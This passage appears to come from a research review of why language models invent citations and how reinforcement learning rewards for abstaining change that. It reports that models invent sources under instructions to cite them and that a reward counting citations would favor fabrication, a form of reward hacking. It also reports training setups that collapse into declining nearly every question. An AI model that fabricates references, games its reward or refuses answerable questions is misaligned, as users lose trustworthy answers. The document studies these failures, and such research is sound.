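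The evidence for the increase in post-trained models is stronger than for the decrease in base models. The three original base models mostly stopped citing anything when the prompt asked for citations, so they had little opportunity to fabricate. Naboulsi doesn't know why the base version of Qwen2.5 72B instead rose from 47.8% to 71.7%, much like a post-trained model.

The long-answer prompt tests whether models invent more citations because they write more. Among post-trained models in the set of twelve, it led to fabrication in about 45% of answers, compared with about 74% for the citation prompt. The difference is 28.4 points with the correction and 12.6 without it, so asking for sources increases fabrication more than asking for length does.

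Some of that difference arises because the citation prompt asks for at least two citations, and one fabrication is enough for the whole answer to count as fabricated. If each citation had an independent 50% chance of being invented, half of the answers with one citation would count as fabricated, compared with three-quarters of those with two. When Naboulsi adjusted the result from fifteen checkpoints for the number of citations, the odds ratio fell from 6.75 to 2.28, where 1 would mean no effect. The adjustment doesn't fully separate the effect of the request from the effect of citation count, because the request itself changes how many citations a model gives. Still, much of the effect seems to be that post-trained models cite more, and some of the additional citations are false.

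When the prompt asked for sources, the same model invented them about twice as often. Its knowledge was the same, so fabrication can't depend only on what a model can recall.

### Permission to abstain

Naboulsi describes his models' abstention rate as near zero. He contrasts this with another group's test, in which leading 2026 models went from never abstaining to abstaining 27.3% of the time after the prompt changed. He attributes the difference to his models being smaller and older.

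His own counts show a larger response. Under the abstention prompt, the share of answers containing any citation fell from 67.7% to 31.9%. Both descriptions can be right if the models seldom said outright that they didn't know but often left out the citation.

His totals also put an upper limit on fabrication under the abstention prompt. Under the plain prompt, 39.5% of the post-trained models' answers contained a fabricated citation. Subtracting the fabrications he reports for the other prompts from the overall total leaves at most about 19% under the abstention prompt. One instruction therefore cut fabrication by more than half, as the incentive explanation predicts.

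It is less clear whether the models mainly dropped invented citations. Among answers from all twelve checkpoints that contained a citation, the share with an invented one fell from about 49% to 43% or less. A figure near 43% would mean the models gave up real citations almost as readily as invented ones, which would support the self-knowledge explanation, while a much lower figure would mean they were more selective.

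### Reading fabrication from activations

Naboulsi also trained probes on Tülu 3 8B to see whether its activations differ between real and invented citations. One probe, trained to separate true from false general statements, reached an AUROC of 0.947 on statements it had not seen but 0.434 on citations, no better than probes trained on shuffled labels. A second probe, trained on citations from half of the questions and tested on citations from the other half, reached 0.886.

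The activations therefore contain information about which citations are invented, but a probe needs examples of citations to find it. Orgad and colleagues found the same pattern across their tasks. To check whether the second probe was only detecting difficult questions, Naboulsi measured difficulty by the base model's tendency to cite anything. Difficulty predicted from the same activations separated real from invented citations with an AUROC of only 0.522.

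That control is coarse, since the measure has just five possible values, and it doesn't rule out other shortcuts. Of the citations sent to the judge, 57% of the legal ones and 27% of the medical ones were real, so a probe could do somewhat better by recognizing the field. The probe also read the activations at the words of the citation, so it may have detected a problem that was visible only after the model had written the reference, too late to prevent it without a second step. Naboulsi had planned to probe a 70-billion-parameter model but had the resources to run only a compressed copy of the small one.

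### What a careless rater would reward

In the remaining experiment, Naboulsi built a stand-in for a rater who doesn't check sources. It scores an answer by how many citations it contains, how closely they follow standard formats, and how plausible their authors and journals look. He trained it on answers from Tülu 3, then used it to score 3,600 pairs of OLMo 2 answers, each with one from the base model and one from the finished model. The finished model's answer scored higher in 86% of the pairs.

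When both answers had the same number of citations, the preference almost vanished, at 51.6%, and nearly all of those pairs were ties. The stand-in was rewarding the number of citations, and realistic-looking details added almost nothing. A training reward that counted sources without checking them would therefore favor models that fabricate more. This shows only what such a reward could do, because Naboulsi didn't examine any reward model that developers had used to train these checkpoints.

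Instruction-following explains the main result as well as reward hacking does. Post-training teaches models to do what a user asks. A model that is asked for two citations and can't check its own memory will supply two, and some will be false, even if no reward favored false ones. The long-answer prompt rules out length as the cause, but not instruction-following. Naboulsi acknowledges this and concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven. A researcher could test the two explanations by training copies of one model with different rewards, one for any citation and the other only for citations that exist. Naboulsi didn't vary the rewards in training, so his study is evidence about prompts and stages of training, not about what caused the behavior.

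The measurements also have weaknesses. Naboulsi was the only person who labeled citations by hand, so nobody knows how often a second annotator would have disagreed. On 150 hand-labeled citations, his combination of lookups and judge had an estimated accuracy of 72%, while calling every citation real would have scored 55%. About a fifth of its fabrication verdicts were wrong. Partway through the run, the judge also became more likely to call a citation fabricated, and the share of such verdicts rose from 37% to 49%. He found no sign that this shift affected some stages of training more than others, so the differences between stages are more reliable than the rates themselves.

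The study is a preprint by a single author. It tested models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, so it provides no direct evidence about leading commercial chatbots. But the author registered his predictions in advance and reported that the main one failed, so selective reporting is less of a concern than usual.

### Fewer inventions by newer models

All of Naboulsi's models date from 2024, and newer ones seem to invent far fewer references. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the references GPT-3.5 gave in short literature reviews were fabricated, and 18% of GPT-4's. GPT-4o did no better in a later study of six mental health reviews, fabricating nearly 20% of 176 references, according to Nature. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said the model produced fewer fake citations, according to Nature's *Can researchers stop AI making up citations?* (2025). Mark Steyvers, a cognitive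 scientist at the University of California, Irvine, told Nature that the model still didn't say "I don't know" often enough.

The broadest evidence of a decline comes from *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), which retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. With Walters and Wilder's prompts, recent models such as GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated citations, though some models still did. The paper classifies a finding as expired when the trend across models has fallen to a fifth or less of the original effect. By this rule, 44% of the findings had expired, including the one on fabricated citations. The findings on hallucinations in niche fields and invented names of software packages had weakened but not expired.

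Nature reported the analysis in November 2026. According to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarizes that report, the work appeared as a blog post without peer review. The expiry rule is also fairly loose. If it applies directly to the original 55%, the finding could expire while up to 11% of citations are still invented.

Invented citations have become more common in published papers. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues checked 21.6 million references in 500,000 scientific papers, according to Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026). Papers with suspect references rose from 6.3 per 10,000 in 2023 to 15.4 in 2025 and 23 in early 2026. Two experts examined 400 of the suspect references and confirmed that 85.8% were fictitious. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, reports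 a similar rise across 111 million references and conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 invented citations in 2025.

Estimates of how many publications contain invented references differ widely. Infobae's *Miles de publicaciones científicas podrían incluir citas inventadas por inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes an analysis by Nature and the company Grounded AI, which suggests that more than 110,000 of about 7 million publications from 2025 contain invalid references. That is about 1.6%, roughly ten times Topaz's rate for the same year. Topaz checked only references with a digital identifier, which a chatbot's invented references may often lack.

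The two trends are compatible. Topaz suggested that fabricated references are increasing in papers because more researchers use language models, including older ones. Papers also take months to appear, so those published in early 2026 may contain text from 2024 or 2025 models. The number of fabricated references in papers depends on how much people use models and how carefully they check the output, so it can't show whether a given model has become more honest.

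### What a decline means for each explanation

A model will invent fewer references if it has memorized more real ones, if it looks them up, or if it leaves them out when unsure. Only the last requires the model to recognize its uncertainty and act accordingly. Walters and Wilder's prompts make it easier to rely on memorized references, because a model writing a literature review can choose what to cite and stay with famous works. The prompts therefore provide little evidence of what the model would do if a user asked for one particular obscure paper.

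Looking references up also helps, but doesn't remove the problem. Tay argues in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that most modern systems search the web, but false records online can mislead them. Google Scholar, for example, creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, so an invented work can get a record that looks genuine. Naboulsi cites a study in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated 17–33% of the time, even though they search a database of cases before answering.

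The incentive explanation would account for a decline if developers had begun to penalize false citations, which is plausible because software can check whether a cited work exists much more easily than it can check a private person's birthday. Newer models should then decline to name a source when they don't know one, while still naming most of the sources they do know. If developers mainly added knowledge and search, as the self-knowledge explanation suggests, fabrication should fall for well-known works but persist for obscure ones whenever search is unavailable. Queen and Zou found that hallucinations in niche fields have decreased but not disappeared, which is some evidence for the self-knowledge explanation, though their finding doesn't separate abstentions from correct answers.

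Asking current models Naboulsi's questions with search switched off could help decide between the two explanations. Researchers would need to count correct citations, invented citations and abstentions separately for each kind of source. A model with usable self-knowledge should abstain on nearly all the nonexistent sources, still name the well-known ones, and cite obscure ones mainly when it is right.

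## Rewarding "I don't know" in reinforcement learning

Naboulsi compared models that other developers had trained, so he couldn't tell which rewards had led the models to invent citations. In a reinforcement learning experiment, researchers set the reward themselves. Several groups have rewarded models for saying "I don't know", and most report fewer false statements. The drop could come from better self-knowledge or only from answering fewer questions.

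### How to tell better judgment from more silence

Suppose a model answers all 1,000 questions in a test and gets 400 right. After training with a reward for abstaining, it answers 500 and gets 300 right. Its errors fall from 600 to 200, and its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 40% to 60%.

If the original model had abstained on 500 questions at random, about 200 right answers would have been left. The trained model gave 300, so its abstentions weren't random. But the original model may already have had the information it needed to choose which questions to skip. Researchers can test this by ranking its 1,000 answers by its confidence and keeping the top 500. If 300 of those are right, training has only moved the threshold for answering, and a simple confidence cut-off would have done the same. If the trained model had got 360 right, it would have beaten the cut-off.

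| How the 500 answers are chosen | Right | Wrong | Attempted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 200 | 300 | 40% |
| By the original model's confidence | 300 | 200 | 60% |
| By a trained model with better discrimination | 360 | 140 | 72% |
| Perfectly | 400 | 100 | 80% |

Repeating the ranking with every possible cut-off gives a curve of attempted accuracy against coverage. In this example, the curve starts at 40%, when the model answers everything, and reaches 60% at half coverage. Abstaining at random would give a flat line at 40%. A reward that only makes the model more cautious moves it along the curve, while better discrimination raises the curve. A model trained to abstain usually has one fixed level of caution, so it appears as a single point. If that point lies above the original model's curve at the same coverage, training has done more than make the model cautious.

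Even a point above the curve doesn't prove better self-knowledge, because training may also have improved the answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, separate the two effects with an exact formula for the error rate among attempted answers:

error rate = original error rate ÷ coverage − answering gain − (share declined ÷ coverage) × abstention precision

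The answering gain is the net number of wrong answers that training turned into right ones, divided by the number of questions answered. Abstention precision is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong. With the cut-off in the example, the original model got 400 of the 500 declined questions wrong, so abstention precision is 0.8 and the error rate is 1.2 − 0 − 0.8 = 0.4.

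A trained model with 360 right answers has an error rate of 0.28. It could reach this result by raising abstention precision to 0.92 without changing any answers, which would mean better self-knowledge. It could also keep the precision at 0.8 and turn 60 wrong answers into right ones, which would mean more knowledge but no better self-knowledge.

### Rewards for accuracy alone

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several replies to each question, and a program or another language model scores them. Training then makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. Suppose a group of eight contains two right answers, two abstentions and four wrong answers. The table shows how far each reply's score is from the group's average under two reward schemes.

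| Reply | Accuracy-only reward | Distance from average | Three-valued reward | Distance from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +1 | +1.5 | +1 | +1.25 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.75 |

The accuracy-only reward makes abstaining less likely whenever at least one reply in the group is right. If none is right, every reply gets the same score and the model learns nothing from the question, so this reward can't encourage abstention.

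In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) wrote mathematics problems that were ambiguous or lacked necessary information. They found that standard reinforcement learning could cut the rate at which models refused such problems by more than 80%. Including 10% unanswerable problems in the training data restored much of the appropriate refusal, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

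*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 sets of questions, including some with false premises or no known answer. Training models to reason at length worsened abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which developers train reasoning models on. Larger models did little better than smaller ones.

Many of these questions have visible flaws, so a model can detect them without judging its own memory. The recovery with only 10% unanswerable problems suggests that accuracy-only training had suppressed the habit of declining such questions without destroying the ability to recognize them. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) supports this, reporting that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but often fail to decline unsolvable ones.

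Models can also stop declining questions that require recalling facts when they are rewarded for accuracy alone. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on Natural Questions with such a reward. Before training, the model declined 32.5% of the questions, and afterward it declined none. Its right answers rose from 23.0% to 37.0%, and its wrong answers from 44.5% to 63.0%.

Accuracy-only training may also damage the signals that a cut-off needs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that it often weakened a model's own confidence signals. A probe they refitted to the trained model's activations still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, so the information had mostly survived but was harder to read from the model's output.

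### TruthRL and its three-valued reward

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This one-point penalty sets the correctness threshold at 50%. In training, as in the group example, an abstention scores above the group's average whenever the group contains more wrong answers than right ones.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, then tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The models answered either from memory or with retrieved documents. The researchers count every wrong answer as a hallucination. The table gives averages over the four sets, and every column except the last shows a percentage of all questions.

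| Model and setting | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Attempted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, memory | None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 37.7% |
| Llama, memory | Accuracy only | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 | 36.7% |
| Llama, memory | TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 60.2% |
| Qwen, memory | None | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 | 27.0% |
| Qwen, memory | Accuracy only | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 | 28.8% |
| Qwen, memory | TruthRL | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 | 59.0% |
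| Llama, documents | None | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 | 41.1% |
| Llama, documents | Accuracy only | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 | 52.3% |
| Llama, documents | TruthRL | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 | 70.3% |
| Qwen, documents | None | 38.6 | 46.5 | 14.9 | 45.4% |
| Qwen, documents | Accuracy only | 47.9 | 50.1 | 2.0 | 48.9% |
| Qwen, documents | TruthRL | 37.6 | 14.6 | 47.8 | 72.0% |

TruthRL cut errors by more than half in every setting. Compared with the untrained models, the share of right answers fell by at most 4.1 points, and it rose by 6.7 points for Llama when it had documents. But a developer could have used the same training to improve accuracy instead, and TruthRL's share of right answers was 5.7 to 10.3 points lower than that of models trained that way.

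The gain carried over to the three question sets the models had not trained on. It also appeared on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, where errors fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and right answers rose slightly. A model trained with R-Tuning, which uses labeled examples to teach models to express doubt, declined to answer 91.3% of the same problems. The other factual sets all test general knowledge, so they are a weak test of whether the gain extends to new topics.

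Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. The table shows the results for Llama on CRAG, with the correctness threshold that each reward implies.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Coverage | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 84.6% | 57.7% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 76.0% | 56.6% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 66.3% | 50.5% | 15.8% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 lowered right answers by 6.1 points and wrong answers by only 3.6. Wei and colleagues conclude that the neutral reward works best, but their main score, right answers minus wrong answers, values each outcome the same way the neutral reward does. They also report scores that give an abstention half a point. By that measure, the model trained with the 0.5 reward would score 51.6 and the neutral one 49.2. The reward mainly determines how cautious the model is, so the best reward depends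 on how much caution the examiner wants.

The TruthRL paper attributes the improvement to the model's better grasp of what it knows. On a difficult part of CRAG where almost no method answered correctly, TruthRL declined 84.5% of questions and got the rest wrong. But a model that declined everything would have done even better on those questions, so this result can't show whether TruthRL also declines questions it could answer correctly.

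On a separate set of comparison questions, such as which of two things is larger, errors fell from 39.8% to 16.5%. Abstention rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%, while right answers rose from 49.5% to 68.9%, so most of the drop in errors came from answering more questions correctly.

The main comparison includes prompting, fine-tuning and other reinforcement learning methods, but not the original model with a confidence cut-off below which it abstains. A preliminary result from Wei and colleagues suggests that a cut-off would have helped. When they sampled several replies from the original Llama and took the majority, errors fell while correct answers and abstentions both rose.

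### Rewards that make a model stop answering

A reward for abstaining can also make a model decline almost every question. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer multi-step questions by searching Wikipedia in *To Answer or to Abstain*. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention a fixed amount. With no reward for abstaining, the model answered 49.3% of questions correctly and declined 1.7%. With a reward of 0.05, it declined 99.9% and got none right.

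With a reward of 0.05 for abstaining, a model should abstain only if its chance of being right is below 5%. This model could learn to answer about half the questions, so the reward doesn't justify always declining. The problem comes from how the model learns. Searching takes many steps, while declining takes one. If a group of replies contains only failed searches and one abstention, the abstention scores above the average and becomes more likely. Once the model always declines, every reply in a group gets the same score, and the reward has no further effect.

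*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the collapse to the loss of both the reward signal and the pull of the penalty that training often includes for moving too far from the starting model. A simplified model that can only answer or decline shows how this can happen. Every correction to q, its probability of declining, contains the factor q × (1 − q), which is 0.25 when the model declines half the time but only about 0.001 when it declines 99.9% of the time.

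Zhang, Fan and colleagues avoided the collapse by first fine-tuning the model on 5,000 examples of successful searches by a stronger model. The model then declined 23.9% of questions when the reward for abstaining was 0.20, and 44.1% when it was 0.80.

A model can also stop answering because abstaining has a higher expected reward. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B, on medical multiple-choice questions with an added "I don't know" option. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong answer −1.

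| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: right | Granite: wrong | Granite: declined | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 | 50.8 | 0.0 | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7.0 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 | 6.0 | 78.0 | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 |

Before training, Granite got 46.8% right when it had to answer. A model with that accuracy and no ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones should decline every question once the threshold passes 47%, and Granite came close to that. Qwen started at 67.5% and kept answering. At the highest reward for abstaining, it had lost 19.5 points of right answers and avoided 22.2 points of wrong ones. Abstaining at random on 41% of questions would have lost about 28 points and avoided 13, so Qwen was selective,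 but it still lost almost one right answer for each error it avoided.

Open-ended mathematics problems produced the opposite failure. Granite almost never said "I don't know" before training, so the reward had almost no abstentions to reinforce. After training with a reward of −0.25, it never abstained, although its correct answers rose from 49.6% to 66.0%.

The researchers then tried fine-tuning Granite to say "I don't know" before applying reinforcement learning. When they attached that label to a random 30% of questions, the final model got 35% right and 26% wrong. When they attached it to the questions the original model had missed, the final model got 21.3% right and 33.7% wrong. Only 39% of its attempts were right, a lower accuracy than the original model had on all the questions. Jha and colleagues blame the large share of questions labeled "I don't know" in the second case, about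 60%.

Their test sets had only about 100 questions, so gaps of a few points could be due to chance. They didn't compare the trained models with a confidence cut-off, and they didn't test whether a model trained on one subject would abstain well in another.

Poor grading can also cause over-abstention. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model judge with a simple answer-matching rule, the trained Llama declined to answer about 96% of questions and got almost none right. A rule that rejects correct answers with unexpected wording lowers the reward for answering relative to abstaining.

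### Estimating what a model knows by sampling

The three-valued reward gives the same score for abstaining whether the model usually gets the question right or never does. Gao and colleagues designed KARL so that the reward depends on what the model currently knows. If at least one reply in a group of replies to the same question is right, a right answer gets 1, and abstentions and wrong answers both get −1. If no reply is right, an abstention gets 1 and a wrong answer gets −1.

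KARL trains the model in two stages. The first uses an accuracy-only reward on half of the questions, so that the model improves its answers before it learns to decline. The second uses the new reward on every question. When the researchers used the accuracy-only reward on every question in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining and never started again.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions and tested it on that set, on TriviaQA and on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. The table shows percentages of all questions.

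| Question set | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | None | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 |
| Natural Questions | Accuracy only | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0.0 |
| Natural Questions | Three-valued reward | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 |
| Natural Questions | KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 |
| TriviaQA | None | 71.6 | 27.1 | 1.3 |
| TriviaQA | Accuracy only | 76.8 | 23.2 | 0.0 |
| TriviaQA | Three-valued reward | 61.4 | 6.3 | 32.3 |
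| TriviaQA | KARL | 67.9 | 8.6 | 23.5 |
| BioASQ | None | 55.8 | 43.9 | 0.3 |
| BioASQ | Accuracy only | 66.0 | 34.0 | 0.0 |
| BioASQ | Three-valued reward | 39.0 | 4.0 | 57.0 |
| BioASQ | KARL | 57.7 | 9.5 | 32.8 |

Gao and colleagues say that KARL reduces hallucinations without sacrificing accuracy. This is roughly true compared with the untrained model, and the gain carries over to a new topic, biomedical questions. But KARL's share of right answers was lower than that of accuracy-only training, by 13.6 points on Natural Questions and by more than 8 points on each of the other two sets.

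Much of KARL's advantage over the three-valued reward may come from a lower threshold for answering. On Natural Questions, KARL answered 13.0 percentage points more of the questions, and 60% of the additional answers were right, compared with 75% of the answers given under the three-valued reward. The pattern was the same on the other two datasets. We would expect this if KARL had only lowered the threshold, because a cautious model withholds the answers it is less likely to get right. Comparing KARL with a confidence cut-off on the accuracy-only model would test this directly, but Gao and colleagues didn't include one.

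KARL's definition of knowledge also favors answering, because one right reply in a group is enough for the reward to penalize abstaining. *REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule with groups of 16. If the model gets a question right only 10% of the time, there is an 81% chance that at least one of 16 replies will be right, so this rule will usually discourage the model from declining the question.

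REIN also trains the model to write a short reflection between its reasoning and its final answer, and rewards the model when the reflection correctly judges whether the reasoning reached the right conclusion. On the MATH problems, Qwen2.5 7B trained with REIN answered 83.5% and got 61.0% of those right. A model trained with TruthRL answered 85.0% and got about 57% of those right. The ordinary Qwen2.5 7B Instruct answered everything and got 49.8% right.

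REIN did this without losing right answers. It solved 50.9% of all the problems, counting those it declined as unsolved, so the model probably solved some that it would previously have got wrong. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, REIN answered 93.5% of the questions and got 86.5% of those right. R-Tuning answered 95.2% and got 86.1% of those right, which is practically the same result.

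The reflections provide more direct evidence of self-assessment. On GSM8K, REIN's reflections endorsed 11% of its wrong answers, compared with 33% for the Instruct model. A model that distrusted all its reasoning would also score well on this measure, but REIN still answered 93.8% of the questions. These results concern mathematics and commonsense reasoning, where a model can check its own steps, and don't show that it could recognize that it had never learned someone's birthday. Huang and colleagues compared REIN with prompting and training methods, but not with abstaining when the original model's confidence fell below a cut-off.

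Zhang, Fan and colleagues sampled their search model's answers in advance to estimate how often it got each question right, then gave a larger reward for abstaining on questions it usually missed. They also adjusted the reward during training if the model abstained too often or too rarely. They report that this raised accuracy on attempted questions from 55.9% to 66.2%, while the share of all questions it answered correctly fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%.

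That comparison is between a model that declined 1.2% of questions and the new one, which declined 19.2%. When the models decline similar shares of questions, the gain over a fixed reward is much smaller. With a fixed reward of 0.20, the model declined 23.9% and got 64.9% of its attempts right. One version with the adjustable reward declined 22.5% and got 66.4% right. Among more cautious models, one with a fixed reward declined 33.8% and got 70.8% right, while one with the adjustable reward declined 30.6% and got 69.9% right. The adjustable reward was safer to train with because it didn't collapse, but it didn't make the model much better at choosing which questions to decline. The training questions came from the same three sets used for testing, so the study didn't examine new topics.

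### Training compared with a confidence cut-off

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, made the missing comparison by testing three methods on Qwen3 14B. In the first, they used reinforcement learning to train the model to answer or abstain according to a threshold stated in the question. In the second, they left the original model unchanged and showed its answer only if its rescaled P(True) score, the probability it gave to its own answer being true, was above the threshold. In the third, they trained a copy of the model, which they call a selector, to judge the original's answers, using 8,000 answers that they had marked right or wrong.

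The table gives averages at thresholds of 65% and 85%, neither of which the researchers used in training. The score rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones according to the threshold, and always abstaining earns zero.

| Method | TriviaQA: coverage | TriviaQA: errors among answers | TriviaQA: score | Natural Questions: coverage | Natural Questions: errors among answers | Natural Questions: score |
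|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement learning version | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Original model with a cut-off | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Original model with a trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, reinforcement learning greatly improved the original model's score, but the simple cut-off did better. At the 65% threshold, the cut-off answered 40.2% of questions with an error rate of 23.0%. The reinforcement-learned model answered far fewer questions with almost the same error rate, so its trade-off between coverage and error was probably no better than the original model's. It also barely became more cautious when the threshold rose from 65% to 85%, with coverage falling by only about 2 percentage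 points.

The selector provides much stronger evidence of improved discrimination. At the 65% threshold, it answered about 41% of questions, nearly the same share as the cut-off did, but its error rate was 16.2% instead of 23.0%. Both methods chose from identical answers, so better answering can't explain the difference. The selector raised the AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.779 to 0.852. Merely adjusting the original score with the same training labels brought no improvement, so the selector had learned to use information that the score didn't contain.

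The selector had trained only on TriviaQA, but its AUROC on Natural Questions also rose, from 0.648 to 0.787, which means it ranked its answers better there. Its probabilities were still too high, so it answered too often and would have scored better by abstaining on every question.

The reinforcement learning used only 504 questions, results varied widely between repeated runs, and automatic grading marked some correct answers as wrong. Terven and colleagues therefore consider their reinforcement learning results inconclusive, and more training might produce better results.

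Other attempts to teach a model to follow a stated threshold have had mixed results. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training with the penalty rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, in which each question stated a randomly chosen threshold. The refusal rate hardly changed with the threshold, and the model often declined too much even when errors carried no penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that its method does teach models to adapt to a stated confidence target.

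### Rewarding the order of a model's confidences

Researchers can also reward accurate confidence instead of abstention. A common method asks the model to give a confidence score with each answer, and rewards scores closer to 1 when the answer is right and closer to 0 when it is wrong. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this pushes scores to the extremes, so many answers share the same score and a cut-off can't separate them.

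The CARE method ranks a set of recent answers to different questions by confidence and finds the lowest cut-off that keeps the error rate within a chosen limit. It rewards right answers above the cut-off and wrong answers below it, and penalizes the rest. For example, if the cut-off is 0.5, a right answer earns 0.04 at a confidence of 0.7 and loses 0.04 at 0.3. CARE repeats this for several error limits and adds rewards for using a wide range of confidence values.

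The table shows results after training on mathematics. "Coverage at 5%" is the largest share of questions a model can answer with at most 5% of its answers wrong. The average error rate is taken over all levels of coverage.

| Method | Maths: coverage at 5% | Maths: average error rate | Maths: accuracy | Other topics: coverage at 5% | Other topics: average error rate | Other topics: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
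| Accuracy only | 0.0% | 31.0% | 70.3% | 0.0% | 50.1% | 49.5% |
| Each confidence rewarded separately | 0.8% | 19.3% | 73.1% | 4.9% | 38.7% | 56.6% |
| Separate classifier | 33.6% | 12.8% | 73.7% | 1.5% | 45.2% | 52.5% |
| CARE | 42.4% | 12.5% | 73.1% | 15.9% | 37.7% | 53.6% |

On mathematics, CARE was as accurate as the method that rewards each confidence separately, but its average error rate was much lower, at 12.5% compared with 19.3%. The improvement therefore came from ranking its answers better by confidence. Average error rate is a more reliable measure of this improvement than coverage, which rose from 0.8% to 42.4%. Coverage exaggerates the improvement because a few errors among answers that share the top confidence can reduce it to almost zero.

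The information was also available to a separate classifier, which did almost as well as CARE on mathematics. CARE's advantage is that the model can report its own confidence and apply some of this ability to other topics. But the gain on those topics was small. The average error rate fell by 1 point, accuracy was 3 points lower, and two other methods matched CARE's average error rate. When Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained on multi-step Wikipedia questions instead, coverage at 5% on other topics rose from 12.3% to 23.6%.

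### How much of the gain is self-knowledge

TruthRL's results allow a rough estimate of how much of the fall in errors comes from lower coverage. The accuracy-only models were trained the same way, except that their reward gave abstentions no separate value, and they answered almost everything. The table shows how many errors they would have made if they had abstained at random until their coverage matched TruthRL's. Errors are percentages of all questions.

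| Model and setting | Errors, accuracy only | Errors after random abstention | Errors, TruthRL | Share of the fall from lower coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, memory | 63.3 | 32.6 | 20.5 | 72% |
| Qwen, memory | 70.6 | 22.4 | 12.9 | 84% |
| Llama, documents | 47.7 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 61% |
| Qwen, documents | 50.1 | 26.7 | 14.6 | 66% |

Answering fewer questions would by itself have produced 61–84% of the reduction. The rest shows that the models chose which questions to decline better than chance, but not that training taught them to do so.

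Zhang, Wang and colleagues retrained three models with TruthRL and compared them with the starting models on three sets of factual questions, at the same coverage (the share of questions answered). When they withheld the starting models' answers whose wording had a low probability, 59.5% of the withheld answers were wrong. When they instead used semantic entropy, which compares several sampled answers, 84.6% were wrong. Of the questions that the TruthRL models declined, the starting models had got 84.3% wrong. On average, therefore, training with a reward for abstention was no better at selecting which questions to decline than comparing the starting model's own repeated answers.

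TruthRL still had a lower error rate than the cut-off, because it gave better answers. The answering gain was positive in all nine pairings of model and question set and averaged 5.1 points. Wei and colleagues attribute their improvement to the model better recognizing what it knows, but in this comparison it seems to come from more accurate answers.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues then trained models for accuracy alone and used a probe to decide which answers to withhold. At the same coverage, this method's error rate averaged 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. It beat R-Tuning by 8.1 points and another method for rewarding abstention by 9.4 points. The lead over TruthRL is small, and the probe needs labeled answers and access to activations. But a developer can change the probe's cut-off at any time, whereas TruthRL's coverage barely changed even when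 the researchers retrained it with different rewards.

TruthRL achieves somewhat more than the comparison with semantic entropy suggests. Semantic entropy requires several answers to each question, while TruthRL decides within a single reply and chooses which questions to answer far better than a cut-off on the model's word probabilities does. Training seems to have taught the models to act in one reply on uncertainty that previously showed up only across several. This is useful for honesty, and the incentive explanation predicts it for a model with an unused signal.

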